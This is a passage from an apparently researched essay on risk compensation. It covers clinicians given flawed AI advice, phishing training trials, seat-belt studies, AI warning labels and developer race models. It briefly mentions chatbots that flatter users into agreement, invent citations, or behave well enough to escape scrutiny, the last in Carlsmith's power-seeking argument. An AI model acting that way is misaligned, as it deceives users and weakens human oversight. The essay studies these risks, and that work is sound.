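Three physicians scored the reasoning in each answer without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average. If the other three were unaffected,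 a 14-point loss across all six means an average loss of about 28 points on the flawed ones.

Twenty hours is long for workplace training, and the course clearly did not make these physicians immune to flawed advice. But every participant had taken it, so we can't tell from the trial how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the damage, or they might have lost the same 14, in which case it did nothing. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The physicians who received flawed advice on three cases also lacked the good advice that the other group had on those cases, so some of the 14 points may reflect missing help rather than misplaced trust.

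*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of a voice-based assistant, notes that in some recent work doctors with AI-literacy training seem to gain more from language models. This compares separate trials with different doctors, models and cases, so the training may not be the reason.

The researchers who ran the Pakistani trial reported another in 2026, with 72 physicians who had all had AI training. Those who also saw cues about how accurate the AI's advice was likely to be, drawn partly from other models, scored 7.6 points higher. This is good evidence that a technical aid can help trained people. The trial included no untrained physicians, so we can't tell from it whether training and the aid reinforce each other.

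Some invented scores show why. Suppose that trained physicians score 70 without the cues and 77.6 with them, and that untrained physicians score 60 without them. If the cues raise the untrained physicians' score to 75, training adds 10 points without the cues but only 2.6 with them, so the two are substitutes. If the cues raise it only to 62, because untrained physicians don't know how to interpret them, training adds 15.6 points with the cues, so the two are complements. The observed gain of 7.6 points fits both cases equally well. The cues will also be falsely reassuring when all the models agree on a wrong diagnosis, which can happen because models share many of their mistakes.

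All of these experiments used written cases or planted errors, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where a chatbot assisted some consultations and not others. The researchers compared notes from the two groups to see whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. They could hardly tell the notes apart, and they found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctors had checked its work.

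### Knowing about AI and knowing when it is wrong

People can also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help, and knowing more about AI doesn't seem to protect them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked through 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each. On average they solved 13.0 problems and believed they had solved 16.5. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, so it barely indicated whether an answer was right. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

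Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21. A second study, which offered 452 participants a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately, found a correlation of 0.20. These results are too limited to show that AI literacy makes people overconfident. At a correlation of 0.2, technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The ratings were self-reported, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may simply overrate themselves in general. Nobody in either study received any training. Critical appraisal of AI, the part of the questionnaire closest to the aims of literacy courses, had an even weaker link with overestimation, which was not statistically significant in the first study.

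The second study also complicates the idea that AI causes the overconfidence. The 245 participants who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, while the 207 who worked alone overestimated theirs by 3.9. The ChatGPT users did solve more problems, 13.3 against 9.7.

Trials that do teach people something have given mixed results. In *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students, chosen at random, first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Students followed the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct suggestions. A general warning can make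 people more suspicious of a tool without helping them tell when it is wrong, so they lose some of its benefit and get no protection.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a better outcome. An AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two results are compatible because deciding when to ask a model and how to follow up is a habit that a class can practise, while spotting a wrong answer to a puzzle usually requires solving it.

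*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a trial with 704 participants, some of whom received feedback that prompted them to reflect on their own thinking while they used an AI assistant. The feedback reduced how much of their thinking they handed over to the assistant. It did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test or at telling which of their answers were right. Participants tended to underestimate themselves, unlike those in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, so people working with AI are not always overconfident. The feedback is closer to a technical safeguard than to a course, because it comes with the tool and reaches people when they need it.

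The strongest recent evidence for teaching concerns misinformation in general, not AI. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar, run with a government agency. Pupils in the programme took classes over four months on how to judge health claims. Afterwards they were better than the comparison group at telling true claims from false ones, and relied less on unreliable sources. Four months later the gains remained and had spread to political claims, which the course had not covered. The pupils' parents had also improved. These results come from survey answers, and a pupil who correctly identifies a false rumour in a survey may still share it. But the experiment shows that months of in-person lessons can improve judgement.

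### Lessons from phishing

Computer security has the longest record of training ordinary people to resist deception. In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, a colleague or an IT department in an email to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. Many employers run an annual security course, often because regulators or insurers expect one. Many also send their staff fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. This is called embedded training, and it is based on the idea that people learn best just after making a mistake.

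Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested an annual course and embedded training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital had randomly assigned them to one of four styles of embedded training, shown when they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. Employees given embedded training had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The annual course showed no benefit, as employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date.

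The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Under 2% of recipients clicked on an email about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A hospital that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see failures fall from about 31% to under 2%, and could credit its training even if the training had no effect. Ho and colleagues suspect that some of the older, more favourable studies made a similar mistake, because they followed employees over time without an untrained group for comparison.

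If the reviewers in the last section's example responded to training as these employees did, their miss rate would fall from 50% to about 45%, not to 25%. Even with the poorer filter, training would then prevent 10 harmful events a year instead of 50. Preventing those 10 events is worth $200,000, so the $400,000 programme would no longer pay for itself.

The gain looks smaller still when an attacker needs only one victim. Suppose a phishing email goes to 20 people who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, that figure falls only to 82%.

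One reason for the poor results is that employees spent little time on the training. More than half of visits to the advice page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. In earlier laboratory studies, volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Embedded training also misses most staff because it reaches only those who click. In a typical month that was about 10% of staff, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months, including hundreds who fell for the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

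One encouraging result came from interactive training, which made employees answer questions about an example email. Among those assigned to it, employees who had completed a session were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who had not. They may have learned something, or conscientious people may both finish their training and read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues argue that conscientiousness can't be the whole explanation, because people who finished the static pages of advice did no better than those who did not. That is a fair argument, but the interactive version took more effort to finish and fewer people finished it, so those who did may have been a more diligent group. Settling the matter would require a trial in which everybody finished the training.

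An earlier experiment had a worse outcome. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees were sent to a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the untrained half's 3,087, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. A specialist firm had designed the page according to accepted good practice, but reading it was voluntary.

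The researchers suggest a possible reason, based on a questionnaire that only 151 employees completed. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had rescued them from a real attack. This would be risk compensation caused by the training itself.

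Making the training compulsory doesn't seem to help. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study by Lain and others at a partner company, found no benefit from forcing it on the employees most likely to fall for phishing. Employees fell for emails more from inattention than from ignorance. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the follow-up, training brought a small improvement, but so did emails that only warned of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the reminder that phishing exists, and a reminder costs much less than a course. The effects of both reminders and lessons wear off. Several studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that people's gains on security quizzes had vanished within four or five months, and one found that they lasted only a month. Even specialists can lose skill, as endoscopists who grew used to AI help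 seem to have done.

A simple technical aid did much better in the company that Lain and colleagues studied. A third of the employees saw no warning on the simulated emails, a third saw a short note that the message looked suspicious, and a third saw a longer note with reasons. The three groups clicked 3,964, 1,427 and 1,289 times, so the short note cut clicks by 64%, and adding reasons brought no significant further benefit. Here the employee acts on what the software flags, and better flagging reduced clicks immediately. But the result overstates how well the software would work in practice, because the company put the notes on every simulated email and on no genuine ones. A real filter would miss some attacks and flag some innocent messages, and people who see many false alarms learn to ignore them.

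The company assigned warnings and training independently, so some employees had both, some had one and some had neither. This design, which the trials with physicians lacked, could show whether training helps people more or less when they also see warnings, but Lain and colleagues report the two effects separately.

Lain and colleagues also found a much better use for employees' judgement. The company had added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes of its delivery. They estimate that if attackers targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. The IT department could then block the email for everyone else. Only 68% of reports were correct, but that hardly mattered, because a slower and stricter filter sorted them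 and left about one and a half emails a day for a person to examine. In the last five months of the experiment, staff reports could have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

The same workforce was thus poor at stopping attacks, since one click was enough to let an attack through, but good at detecting them. Detection needed only a few people to notice, which is close to Varian's best-shot case. Employees who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more, so a company can improve detection without a training course. Ho and colleagues, who did not study reporting, conclude that a hospital with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures. They suggest physical security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Both still work when an employee has been fooled.

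### What checking costs

People who ignore security advice may have a good reason. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that experts treat users' time as if it had no value. When a harm strikes few people, it can be serious for each of them and still be smaller in total than the burden of a small daily precaution that everyone has to take.

Herley's main example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. About 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year, and Herley assumed that each victim spent 10 hours, or 600 minutes, recovering. The expected loss per user was therefore 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, so even if it prevented all phishing, users would spend 164 times as much time as they saved.

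The same calculation can be done in money. Herley valued time at twice the American minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour, so one hour from each of the 180 million adults online was worth $2.6 billion. At that rate, the time victims lost was worth about $96 million a year, while a minute a day from every adult online was worth about $15.9 billion a year. Direct losses to phishing added perhaps $60 million, or 33 cents per user, and banks usually refunded those losses.

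To break even, the advice could take up no more than 2.22 minutes a year, which is about 0.36 seconds a day. Herley gives this figure for advice that halves the risk, but it actually assumes that the advice removes the risk altogether. Advice that halves it could take up only 0.18 seconds a day. In general, a precaution is worth its cost only if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

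Herley assumed the figure of a minute a day rather than measuring it, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Someone who checks only the occasional suspicious link might spend a few minutes a year. The calculation also covers only private individuals, whose worst outcome was usually a week of sorting out the problem with their bank. A hospital employee who clicks on the wrong link can expose the records of thousands of patients. Ho and colleagues note that American healthcare organisations reported more than 725 large data breaches in 2023, covering over 133 million records. With harm on that scale, a minute a day could be worth spending if it prevented some of the breaches.

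Herley recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk, to avoid taking up everyone else's time. The phishing trials suggest that this is hard. Embedded training targets people who have just clicked, but most employees click eventually, and extra training for the most susceptible did not help them.

The same rule applies to checking an AI's output. Suppose that a check takes two minutes, that 5% of answers contain a serious error, and that the check catches half of those. Each check then has a 2.5% chance of catching an error, so it is worth making only if an undetected error would be worse than losing 2 ÷ 0.025 = 80 minutes. A wrong drug dose is easily serious enough to justify the check, but a wrong film recommendation isn't. Training that raises the share of errors caught to three-quarters would lower the threshold to 53 minutes, so more checks would be worth making. If the model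 improves and only 1% of its answers contain a serious error, the threshold for an untrained checker rises to 400 minutes. A sensible user will then check less and benefit less from a course in checking.

This should temper the reaction to a much-quoted survey figure. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Some were presumably tidying the wording of an email, where, by Herley's rule, checking isn't worth the effort. But 56% also said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, so the unchecked answers were not all trivial.

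People may also apply the rule in a way that serves their own interests but harms others. An employee who skips a check saves two minutes, while an error may harm a patient or a customer. Explaining how language models work does not change that incentive. An employer could change it by setting aside paid time for checking, or by reserving human checks for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

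## Do people and firms take less care when something else protects them?

Checking an AI's answers less often because the model has improved is an example of risk compensation, and it may be reasonable. Harm rises only if the reduced checking adds more harm than the better model prevents. But people can relax too much, or relax because of a safeguard that hardly works, as some employees may have done after a page of phishing advice made them feel protected. Researchers have debated how often this happens since the 1970s, and much of their evidence concerns cars.

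### Two theories of the driver in a safer car

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required carmakers to install seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied these features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that safer cars made accidents less harmful to drivers, and that drivers responded by taking more risks.

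This reasoning applies even to sensible people. Suppose that driving fast on a trip saves time worth $2 but raises the driver's expected loss from accidents from $1 to $4. A sensible driver goes slowly, because the time saved is worth less than the $3 of extra expected loss. Belts and padding then halve the driver's loss in any crash. Speeding now adds only $1.50 to the expected loss, so the driver speeds, and the expected loss rises from $1 to $2. The driver is still $1 better off overall, but pedestrians get no protection from the belts and padding and face faster cars. If the time saved were worth only $1, the driver would still go slowly and the expected loss would halve to 50 cents. In Peltzman's theory, compensation can therefore be absent, partial or more than complete, depending on what people gain by taking less care.

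In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stricter theory, known as risk homeostasis. It holds that people have a target level of risk, and that they take more risks when they feel safer than the target and more care when they feel less safe. Wilde's driver would speed up just enough to bring the expected loss back to $1. Better equipment would change how people drive, but in the long run only a change in the target could change how much harm they suffer per hour on the road.

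In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde describes safety incentive schemes at two American mines. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one mine and about 2% at the other, and the effect showed no sign of fading over more than a decade. Peltzman's theory also predicts a similar result, because a bonus for avoiding accidents makes each accident more expensive. However, if a device permanently cut deaths without changing how much risk people want to take, that would fit Peltzman's theory but not Wilde's.

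### How much carelessness cancels an improvement?

Whichever theory is right, the earlier arithmetic for backups gives a break-even condition. Suppose a filter's miss rate falls from *t* to *t*′ while a reviewer's rises from *h* to *h*′. Harm is proportional to the product of the two rates, so it increases only if *t*′*h*′ > *th*, or

*h*′/*h* > *t*/*t*′.

A better filter increases harm only if the human miss rate grows by a larger factor than the technical miss rate shrinks. If a filter improves from missing 20% to missing 15%, its miss rate shrinks by a factor of 1.33. If reviewers who used to miss 50% now miss 66.7%, they cancel the improvement. If they miss 80%, harm rises from 100 to 120 events per 1,000. If they miss only 60%, harm falls to 90, but it would have fallen to 75 had they stayed as careful as before, so compensation cancels 15 of the expected 25-event reduction.

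The damage is also limited, because reviewers can't miss more than 100% of events. In this example, a filter that misses fewer than 10% of events leaves people safer than before, even if the reviewers stop reading altogether. Compensation is therefore most dangerous when people mistake a small improvement for a large one.

Adding an AI checker where there was none can improve safety even if people become much less careful. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 6%, while the researcher alone misses 20%. The researcher's own miss rate could rise from 20% to two-thirds before the pair missed more hazards than the researcher originally did alone. With an assistant that spots 60%, the limit would be half. These limits are too high if the assistant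 also makes the researcher's errors more like its own, as AI help seemed to do in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

In a chain of safeguards, the comparison applies to catch rates instead. A detector that flags 50% more errors achieves nothing extra if people reduce the share of its flags that they act on by a third.

### Brakes, belts, caps and masks

Peltzman used death rates from before the safety rules to predict what the rates would have been without them, then compared the prediction with the actual rates. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He found that an increase in deaths outside cars had offset the fall in deaths inside them. By 1984, many researchers believed the rules had failed to save lives, according to Graham and Garber's *Evaluating the effects of automobile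 safety regulation* (1984).

Others disputed Peltzman's finding from the start. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had saved lives and that drivers had offset little or none of the benefit. Peltzman's method was fragile because the rules applied to the whole country, leaving no unaffected drivers for comparison. Anything else that changed in the late 1960s, such as the boom in motorcycling, could be mistaken for an effect of safer cars.

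A taxi company in Munich provided a better test when it fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver brake hard without skidding. Over three years and 747 accidents, the cabs with the new brakes had no fewer accidents than the rest. Observers who did not know which brakes each cab had posed as passengers on 113 trips. They found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Accidents fell later, when the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records. Aschenbrenner and Biehl reported the study in 1994, and it remains among the strongest evidence that people can offset nearly all of a safeguard's benefit by taking less care.

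W. Kip Viscusi found something similar in the home. After the American government required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles in 1972, child poisonings from aspirin fell no faster than the existing trend would predict, and poisonings from other painkillers rose. In a 1984 paper, Viscusi called this a "lulling effect". Parents may have stored medicines less carefully, and some left the awkward caps off. But a 1996 study by Gregory Rodgers credited child-resistant packaging with a fall of about 45% in child deaths from oral prescription medicines, so the caps seem to have worked for those medicines.

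Most evidence on seat belts suggests that drivers don't take less care when they wear them. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them passed seat-belt laws, but at different times. States that had not yet passed a law served as the comparison Peltzman lacked. Higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than official estimates had suggested, and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. When Newfoundland introduced a belt law, researchers compared its drivers with those in Nova Scotia and found no sign that Newfoundland's drivers went faster or followed other cars more closely as a result.

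In one Dutch experiment, people who never normally wore seat belts drove faster, followed more closely and braked later when they buckled up at the experimenter's request. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column by a psychologist who had run an earlier go-kart study, reports this result but concludes that such behaviour doesn't cancel the benefit of protective equipment.

There is little evidence that people take less care when they wear bicycle helmets or face masks. A 2019 systematic review found 23 studies of whether helmets lead to riskier cycling. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. A 2020 review in the *BMJ* covered six mask trials, none of which found that people who wore masks washed their hands less. Later, phone-location data showed that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a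 day at home after mask orders, though these orders often came as businesses were reopening.

### When people compensate

In 2000 the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions that explain much of this pattern. People take less care when they notice a safety measure, believe it protects them, have something to gain by relaxing, and are free to relax. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) summarises these conditions as background to a test of language models.

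The Munich drivers met all four conditions. They could feel the brakes working, a faster trip could earn them more money, and for three years nobody charged them for accidents. Most features in the cars that Peltzman studied fail the first condition. Few drivers think about the steering column's ability to absorb energy, so it seems unlikely to make them drive faster. Seat belts are easier to notice, but unlike the Dutch volunteers, someone who has worn one for years may no longer feel safer for it. Child-resistant caps gave parents an immediate reason to take less care, because a bottle is easier to use with the cap left off.

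The table applies the conditions to AI. The last column contains predictions, not findings.

| Safeguard | Do users notice it? | Can they gain by relaxing? | Expected compensation by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | No | Not applicable | None |
| A filter that blocks harmful answers without saying so | Seldom | Yes | Little |
| A badge that says an answer passed a check | Yes, every time | Yes, they save time | Considerable |
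| Automated tests on code that an AI agent wrote | Yes | Yes, they need not read the code | Considerable |
| A second human reading, with planted errors to measure care | Yes | Little, because the employer sees who misses them | Little |

Developers and employers see safeguards that users don't, so a measure that leaves users' behaviour unchanged may still make a company less careful.

### Do guardrails and warnings reduce checking?

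Some people treat AI as Peltzman's theory describes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, users said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Several deliberately paid less attention to tasks that didn't deserve more. Other lapses went unnoticed until something went wrong. One participant recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A driver who goes too fast usually gets a few frights before a crash, but a person who overlooks an AI's error may never find out, so their confidence can grow uncorrected.

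Automated checks can add to that confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research which found that experienced developers who supervise coding agents assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code. They also trust the agent's plan to describe what it will do. Both shortcuts save time, but tests can catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

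Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, come closest to measuring compensation directly. They built a browser tool in which a second AI model audits each chatbot answer and displays either a warning or the words "No issues detected". The tool ran invisibly for 45 frequent chatbot users for one week, then showed them its verdicts for a second week. All five checking habits in the survey became less common in the second week, but only the drop in seeking alternative viewpoints, from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some users took "No issues detected" to mean that an answer was accurate, which the audit did not establish.

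This fits risk compensation, but the study had no control group, and people may have used their chatbots differently in the second week for other reasons. In the message logs, users questioned or challenged 10.8% of flagged answers when they could see the warning and 8.7% when they could not, but the difference was too inconsistent across users to be significant. This comparison also left out answers without a warning, where compensation should mainly show up. When thinking about using chatbots without the tool after the study, 26 of the 45 users said they now checked more than before the study began. One admitted, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." The tool may have taught people to be careful but also given them a reason to take less care.

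A warning can also fail without making anyone careless. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict to a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong made users trust it slightly less and find it less objective, but users were no less convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that such warnings offer "a false sense of protection", but they did not measure whether anyone felt protected, and warned users were no more susceptible to the chatbot's influence than the others. False comfort is a bigger risk here for legislators, who might require a banner and consider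 the problem solved.

More specific warnings have done better. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a system whose output sometimes contained fabrications. When it contained many, people given warnings tailored to the output answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for people given a standard warning and 56% for those given none. When it contained no fabrications, all three groups scored at least 97%, so the warnings barely affected accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) likewise finds that cues about where AI tends to fail look promising, though evidence on them is limited. People can use a tailored warning to decide what to check, but they may take a clean badge to mean that they needn't check anything.

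None of these experiments isolates the effect of believing that a guardrail is in place. Researchers could isolate it by telling half of a group that a stronger filter was protecting them, giving everyone the same answers containing errors, and counting how many errors each half caught.

### What a label does to everything without one

Labels on AI-generated content create another problem because they can change how people judge unlabeled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social-media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had ordinary photographs, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

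The labels helped people reject false claims, which is some of what legislators want. People rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image beside them had a label, compared with 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images. Overall, these groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

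Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations for the increased belief in false claims with real photographs. People may think that the platform labels everything false, so that a post without a label must be true. Or the labels may direct limited attention towards AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a misleading caption. Only the second explanation involves taking less care, since the first is a misunderstanding of what the label means. Explaining the label may not correct that misunderstanding. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on warnings about disputed content in which posts without a warning gained credibility even after participants had heard how the policy worked. This gives some support to the earlier worry that pupils who learn to look for watermarks may then trust any picture without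 one.

Labels could create more false beliefs than they prevent if they make readers more likely to believe unlabelled false posts. In the experiment, a label cut belief in a false post with an AI image by 2.8 percentage points. If labels also raised belief in every unlabelled false post by one point, a figure invented for illustration, they would increase false belief overall wherever readers saw more than 2.8 unlabelled false posts for each labelled one. The effect may not occur everywhere. Altay and Gilardi, whose study Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found no such spillover when they labelled headlines.

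Findings about the labelled content also vary. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. A label saying that ChatGPT had written the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but did not affect support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short description of generative AI, so it may shrink as people become familiar with the technology. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosing the use of AI reduced trust across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total.

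By contrast, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that labels did not significantly change judged accuracy, persuasion or willingness to share among 1,601 Americans. The messages moved support for various policies by almost ten points on average, whether readers thought an AI or a human expert had written them. The label described the author as an expert AI model, which may have reassured people. Together, this study and the British result suggest that a label can make readers doubt a text a little without making it much less persuasive.

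People might also rely on a label instead of paying attention to the argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were less confident about comments that contained a logical fallacy than about sound ones, but only when no label named the source. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups was not itself statistically significant.

### Developers who race because they feel safer

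Companies, like users, can respond to added protection by taking more risks, and they often have stronger motives to do so. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make its models safe could keep the extra safety, or use it to release a more powerful model sooner. Robert Trager and co-authors have modelled rival developers who face this choice. When safety becomes cheaper, each may spend the saving on performance, and the resulting competition can raise the overall risk of a disaster.

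*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) contains a simpler race that shows how this can happen. Two firms compete for a large prize. A firm that skips precautions works *s* times as fast, which makes the prize worth *s* times as much per unit of time, but with probability *p* it has a disaster and loses everything. Count the prize at normal speed as 1. Two careful firms expect ½ each, and a careful firm that races a reckless one gets nothing. The reckless firm expects (1 − *p*)*s* against a careful rival and half that against another reckless one. If a firm thinks that its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless, it prefers caution only when ½ > 3(1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

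*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If recklessness doubles a firm's speed, the chance of disaster must exceed 83% before caution is the better bet. If better technology cuts this chance from 90% to 70%, both firms switch from careful to reckless work, and each one's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Two firms that could trust each other would stay careful at any risk above 50%. The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that careful firms never have disasters, but here, as with the filter and its reviewers, a partial improvement makes the outcome worse.

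Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that even if a technology is hard to make safe, many people won't necessarily use it unsafely, because developers have their own reasons to be careful, and those reasons grow with the stakes. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But these reasons restrain a firm only if it can see the danger. Carlsmith worries more about systems that behave well enough to be attractive to use than about those that misbehave openly. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), describes a related failure, in which organisations multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number, and ignore the risk.

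Rules can also change how firms behave in a race. In the same two-firm model, punishing reckless firms usually works at least as well as rewarding careful ones, unless the punishment is costly to administer. It also matters which firms the rules cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, plausibly because the general-purpose company leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Adequate standards for both companies raise safety above its unregulated level, because they commit each company to doing its part. All of these results come from mathematical models, and none shows that a real developer responded to safer technology by taking more risk.

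### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures might increase harm even if nobody becomes less careful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

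1. A serious safety failure will happen eventually.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

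Whether a safety measure reduces expected damage can depend on whether failure is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the damage a failure would do grows by one unit a year. If the chance of a first failure is 5% every year for ever, it comes after 20 years on average and does 20 units of damage. A safety measure that cuts the chance to 1% delays the failure to 100 years on average, which raises the expected damage to 100 units. But if the danger lasts only ten years, because researchers then find a permanent solution, the same measure cuts the chance of any failure from 40% to under 10%, and the expected damage from about 2 units to 0.5.

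Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply optimism and doubt that safety can stay ahead of danger. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect control becomes harder with each improvement, while causing damage needs no precision. If AI improves safety measures but also increases the danger, a brief lapse could still be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard will work forever, but weaker reasons to think that failure is certain. In answering another objection, Cappelen and colleagues themselves reject complete confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might ignore us.

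Another reply is that failures after the first also matter. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still right to save the village. People might also learn from an early failure how to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their argument applies again to each new climb, and that lessons may spread too slowly to keep up with AI.

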